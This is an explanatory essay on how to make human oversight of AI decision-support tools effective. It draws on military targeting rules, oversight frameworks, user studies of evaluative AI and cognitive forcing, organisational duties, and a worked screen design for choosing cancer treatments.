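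The directive covers weapons, and a planning system that proposes targets for people to approve is not clearly a weapon. The directive also sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many recommendations an officer may handle. A CNN source quoted by Hindustan Times said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties.

In mid-September 2026, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force. Around the end of that month, according to Keating, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI. The new command changes who runs the programmes but doesn't by itself give the officer who approves a target any new duty.

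Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The United States has not ratified the protocol. It accepts many of these duties as customary law, but does not regard the rule about choosing between targets as absolute. In July 2023, the Pentagon also revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

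These duties fall on people, including the planners, and nobody can discharge them by showing that a tool recommended the target. Legally, though, a commander is judged on the information reasonably available to her at the time. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a commander who honestly and reasonably mistook a school for a barracks would normally not be guilty of one. She would still answer for the order, as the tools' defenders say, but perhaps only by explaining the strike or losing her post.

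Much therefore depends on what counts as feasible. An officer with 90 seconds can't look up a school's website. But if her own side chose the hour of the attack and the number of targets, it also chose how much time she would have. A shortage of time is a better excuse for a crew under missile attack than for a headquarters that planned the first day of a war. It is also a better excuse for the officer who had to keep up with the pace than for the senior commanders who set it.

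Outsiders can rarely test such excuses, because they don't know what the tool recommended or how long anyone looked at the recommendation. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties does not have to state whether AI contributed to an incident, and Klasing asked for this to be made a requirement. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that the senior committee in charge had stopped meeting.

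## What makes the final choice a real one?

An officer with 90 seconds per target and a drone supervisor who can select only one action both make the final choice but have little control over what happens. Researchers have proposed new kinds of screens to give operators a better choice, and new duties for the organisations that employ them. Most tests of these ideas used members of the public, and some proposals have not been tested.

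### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that people oversee a system in order to reduce its risks. They argue that a person does this effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can do something that makes a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
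- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any available action and carry it out, which she can't do if she is exhausted or too bored to pay attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim that stops her.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the task. A factory worker may need only a stop button, while a physician needs to know a lot about the patient and the tool.

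Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that doesn't work, and distinguish them from real but unattractive options. This distinction can be hard to apply, as in the case of the drone supervisor who can select only one action. Refusing that action is a real but foolish option if the action is right, and makes no difference if it is wrong.

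A practical test is therefore to ask whether the operator could still choose an acceptable alternative if the tool favoured a bad option. If she couldn't, she has a pseudo-choice, because she lacks causal power in exactly the cases where she needs to intervene. The cancer physician's choice passes this test, since she could have prescribed the fourth treatment, but she lacked epistemic access because she didn't know the tool had left it out. More actions to choose from would help the drone supervisor, but a list of five treatments instead of three would not help the physician if the safe one was still missing.

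Sterz and colleagues also claim that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Read literally, this would excuse a physician who never opened the tool's information page, whereas Lang and colleagues excuse ignorance only if it isn't the person's fault.

How much the conditions matter also depends on why an organisation wants a person involved. Faas and colleagues suggest that an operator's limited knowledge and influence may matter less if the aim is mainly to improve performance. But if the aim is to prevent ethically bad outcomes, they think designers should make sure the operator has a meaningful choice.

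### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) describes two imaginary friends who give advice. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most decision-support tools follow Bluster's approach, which leads people to fixate on the recommendation or ignore the tool.

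His alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and doesn't necessarily recommend one. He intends it for infrequent decisions with fairly serious consequences, where the person has time to explore. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to skin images, giving evidence for and against several cancer diagnoses. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as another application.

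One way to measure such evidence is to compare how likely a finding is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, the weight of finding x for hypothesis h is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a rough edge appears on 60 per cent of tumours and 15 per cent of other shadows. It is four times as likely on a tumour as on another shadow, so its weight is log 4. If the chance of a tumour was 10 per cent beforehand, finding a rough edge raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a chance of about 31 per cent.

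A tool can add the weights of several findings only if the findings are independent of one another, both among tumours and among other shadows. If it counted "rough edge" and "irregular outline" separately when they describe the same thing, it would multiply the odds by four twice and put the chance of a tumour at 64 per cent. A physician who saw two findings in favour of a tumour and none against could easily be misled.

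*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 302 members of the public. Each person judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price category.

| | Answer and evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
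|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes for 12 houses | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The error score is the Brier score, which measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth. The group that saw evidence on all three prices had the best score and did not take detectably longer than the other groups.

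However, the researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that makes people less willing to agree with it. Compared with showing the answer, showing evidence on all three prices cut agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by 6.6 points. If these effects stayed the same size, showing the evidence would lead to more wrong choices than showing the answer once the AI was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. That threshold would be lower if some people who rejected the AI's wrong answer chose the other wrong price. The experiment therefore only weakly supports hiding the recommendation of a tool that is right on 90 scans out of 100.

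The evidence can also be wrong. For one house, all of it favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. In the evaluative version, two buttons opened the evidence for and against. Kornowicz found no significant improvement in the estimates, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

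Le and colleagues had displayed the evidence from the start and given people only six facts about each house. Either difference, or the difference in tasks, could explain the conflicting results. But a designer who puts the evidence behind a button can't assume that operators will look at it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

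### Helping pilots before they need an answer

A conventional tool proposes another airport only once a pilot can't land at the planned one. The pilot then has to work backwards from the proposal to check whether it makes sense. Forward support helps her reason throughout the flight. It might show that fog is closing in at one nearby airport and that the runway at another is too short for the aircraft. By the time something goes wrong, she already knows a good deal about her alternatives.

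In a 2024 study of 32 professional pilots, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues compared continuous support of this kind with recommendations. Continuous support helped the pilots think beyond what the system covered, and they decided faster when they had it together with recommendations. The study is therefore better evidence for adding continuous support than for removing recommendations. It is more relevant to professional operators than the house-price experiment, but 32 pilots are too few to show whether such a tool would prevent rare, serious mistakes.

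Forward support could help with the problem in the Cheyenne case, where a poor route appeared on the screen before the pilots had assessed the weather. Its main drawback is that it takes up attention during the many hours when nothing is wrong. It also requires time to prepare, which a controller has before a busy evening but a physician may not have before meeting a new patient.

### Making the operator think first, or explain afterwards

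Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can see the tool's advice. They may have to give a provisional answer, wait 30 seconds or ask for the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested these three designs with 199 people in 2021 and found that the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. According to Miller, the reduction was slight and people's performance on the task did not improve significantly.

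People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk he gave preferred Bluster to Prudence, but people may like a demanding adviser such as Prudence in principle and find it tiresome in use. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so a hospital that adopted one might help its most careful physicians most.

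Later work suggests that hiding too much advice can lead to mistakes. In 2022, Gajos and Lena Mamykina found that people made better decisions when they saw an explanation without the recommendation. But in the house-price experiment, people who saw the evidence without the AI's answer disagreed with the AI on 41 per cent of the houses it got right. They had trouble interpreting the evidence without knowing which price it supported.

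Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists were less likely to use AI advice if they had made their own judgement first, even though the AI was more accurate. Raees and Papangelis's review lists cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance on AI, but cites only one study for it. Across all the methods reviewed, it classifies the effects as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six.

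A reflection machine questions the operator after she makes a tentative choice. It might ask the physician why she prefers the second treatment when the patient's father had heart disease. In 2022, Cornelissen and colleagues built a prototype that could ask such questions about medical and legal decisions using very little specialist knowledge. A 2023 paper by Pim Haselager and colleagues described how the idea could work for chronic low back pain. These papers show that such a system is feasible, but not whether its questions improve decisions.

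Unlike cognitive forcing, a reflection machine doesn't hide advice that may be right. Its questions can also bring up facts that count against the operator's choice. But if she gets similar questions twenty times a day, she may learn a stock answer that gets her to the next screen. The machine would work better if it asked questions only when something on record conflicts with her choice.

### What people look at during an alarm

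Operators under pressure may not use the extra information a screen gives them. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Everyone's screen showed written procedures, and about half also had a box with AI suggestions, which named the likely cause of a fault, listed the steps to take and sometimes gave an exact control setting.

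Eye-tracking showed that, during critical alarms, people with AI support looked at the suggestion more than at the procedure. They reacted and recovered faster, reported a lighter workload and followed the prescribed actions more accurately. However, their overall performance and measured awareness of the situation were lower. When several alarms came at once, they struggled to recover the plant and follow the suggested settings precisely.

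The suggestion contained a shorter version of the procedure, adapted to the current fault, so looking at it was not a mistake in itself. But someone who has stopped reading the procedure has nothing to check a bad suggestion against. The study can't show how often this would happen. Abbas and colleagues don't report significance tests for most of the differences between the groups. They also define overall performance by recovery time in one place and by how correctly people stabilised the plant in another, and the group with AI support was faster but scored lower. The paper's abstract even reports that situational awareness increased.

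### What an organisation has to provide

Even a well-designed screen is of little use to an operator who has no time to read it or isn't allowed to reject its recommendations. Her employer needs to give her time, training and the authority to refuse a recommendation, as well as record decisions and settle who chooses the criteria.

A useful record would contain the options on the screen, their order, the figures beside them, the options the tool removed and the rule it used to remove them. It would also contain the operator's choice and her reason. After the patient's heart damage, a reviewer could see from this record within minutes that the 500-patient rule had removed the fourth treatment. This could protect the physician from blame for something she couldn't have known, or show that she had ignored a clear notice.

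How an organisation asks for reasons can change the choice. Sterz and colleagues warn that operators who must file a report whenever they override a tool may avoid overriding it. Asking for a reason only when the physician rejects the top option would therefore push her towards accepting it. The hospital should ask for a one-sentence reason whichever option she picks.

Each criterion also needs a named owner with the authority to set it and the duty to defend it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) gives part of this job to the operator. In its simulated grid, she chooses a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the program favours switching over redispatch. The table shows the average results, with each column given as a percentage of the value for the policy shown as 100 per cent.

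| Setting | Switching | Redispatch | Remaining overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 96% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 85% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1 (switching only) | 100% | 0% | 5.2% |

Moving the setting from 0 to 0.25 changes very little, but moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 removes about four-fifths of the redispatch. A controller who thought of 0.25 as a quarter of the way towards switching would be badly wrong. The trade-off is her choice in a useful sense only if the screen shows her the plans each setting produces.

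Training is the only helpful factor on Sterz and colleagues' list that could improve all four conditions. They recommend letting people practise on cases where the system makes mistakes. This would help the 41 officers in the targeting example who never saw a wrong target among the 20 they reviewed. An employer could also add known errors to routine exercises and count how many its operators catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also recommends making the work stimulating and giving operators some autonomy, because it is hard to stay attentive in a dull job.

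An operator who doubts every option also needs a way to stop or to pass the decision to someone else. Passing it on works only if the other person is available and has the authority to decide, and if the operator won't be penalized for asking. In an emergency, she may have to act first and have a colleague review the decision afterwards.

### Duties that follow control

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, combine many of these measures in a framework for hospitals. They propose that accountability should be proportional to operational control. Physicians would answer for their judgement about the individual patient. Hospitals would answer for testing the tool locally, fitting it into the working day and monitoring its performance. Developers would answer for the tool's design, updates and known limitations.

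Smith and colleagues also wanted the three parties to share responsibility according to what each contributed. In the cancer case, the framework would have added a duty for the hospital to check whether the 500-patient rule left out drugs that its patients needed.

Like that earlier proposal, the framework works better for allocating duties than for dividing blame. It also leaves some cases open. For example, a hospital that can't see how a tool selects drugs controls the tool's use but not its selection rule, so the hospital's contract with the developer would have to require disclosure of that rule.

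Pan and colleagues also propose that the amount of checking should depend on four things:

- how badly a wrong recommendation could hurt the patient
- how urgent the decision is and how hard it is to reverse
- how uncertain the tool is, or how strongly it conflicts with the physician
- whether bias could affect the recommendation for this group of patients.

The physician would need to check a summary of old test results only briefly. For a high-risk decision, she would reason independently and sign a statement of her judgement, with a second review if the case were contested. Pan and colleagues say nobody should delegate treatment selection to AI, so the tool could offer information or options but not decide.

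The framework is a proposal based on existing research, and Pan and colleagues did not test it in a trial. They acknowledge that it could cause delays, paperwork and alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings because they get so many. They also expect poorer hospitals to struggle to find the staff and time for it. They suggest hospitals begin with small pilots and monitor how often physicians override or bypass the safeguards.

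### A screen for the three treatments

A better screen for the cancer physician could combine several of these ideas. The times below are assumptions, partly guided by two figures from the experiments. One cognitive forcing design used a 30-second wait, and people in the house-price experiment took about 90 seconds to compare evidence on three possible answers.

| Part of the screen | What the physician does | Time |
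|---|---|---|
| Blank first page | Enters what matters most to the patient and the treatment she has in mind | 30 seconds |
| Three treatments side by side, none preselected | Compares survival, side effects and hospital visits, with evidence for and against each treatment for this patient | 90 seconds |
| Notice of omitted treatments | Reads how many the tool left out and why | 10 seconds, or 70 if she opens the list |
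| One question about her choice | Considers a fact that counts against it | 20 seconds |
| Reason for the choice | Writes one sentence, which the tool saves with everything it showed | 30 seconds |
| "None of these" button | Chooses another treatment or calls a colleague | None, or about 5 minutes for a call |

The routine parts take three minutes of a ten-minute appointment. Opening the list of omitted treatments adds one minute and calling a colleague adds five, which leaves one minute for the patient. A physician who used the screen for 20 patients a day would spend an hour on the routine parts alone. If the hospital didn't lengthen her appointments, that hour would come out of her time with patients, or she would start to skip parts of the screen.

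The notice of omitted treatments is the part most likely to have saved this patient's heart. Evidence about the three listed treatments could not have revealed a fourth. Having the physician write down her first idea would have helped only if she already knew about the fourth treatment, and a question about the second treatment might not have led her to look for another. Her problem was that the list left out an option, whereas research on these interfaces has concentrated on how people judge the options they are shown.

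A notice listing 40 obscure drugs would be useless, so the tool could name only those that no listed treatment dominates on the limited data available, and state how many patients had taken each. Suppose 300 patients had taken the fourth treatment and none had suffered heart damage. If its true risk were 2 per cent, like that of the second treatment, the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 0.2 per cent. If those patients resembled hers and their doctors had checked their hearts, the physician would have had a good reason to prefer a treatment that the tool had excluded for lack of evidence.

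A hospital that tested its physicians on cases where the screen omitted a good treatment could also switch off different parts of the screen. This would show which parts helped physicians find the treatment and how much time each part took. If asking a physician about her choice added 20 seconds and never helped her find the missing treatment, the hospital could remove the question and leave that time for the patient.
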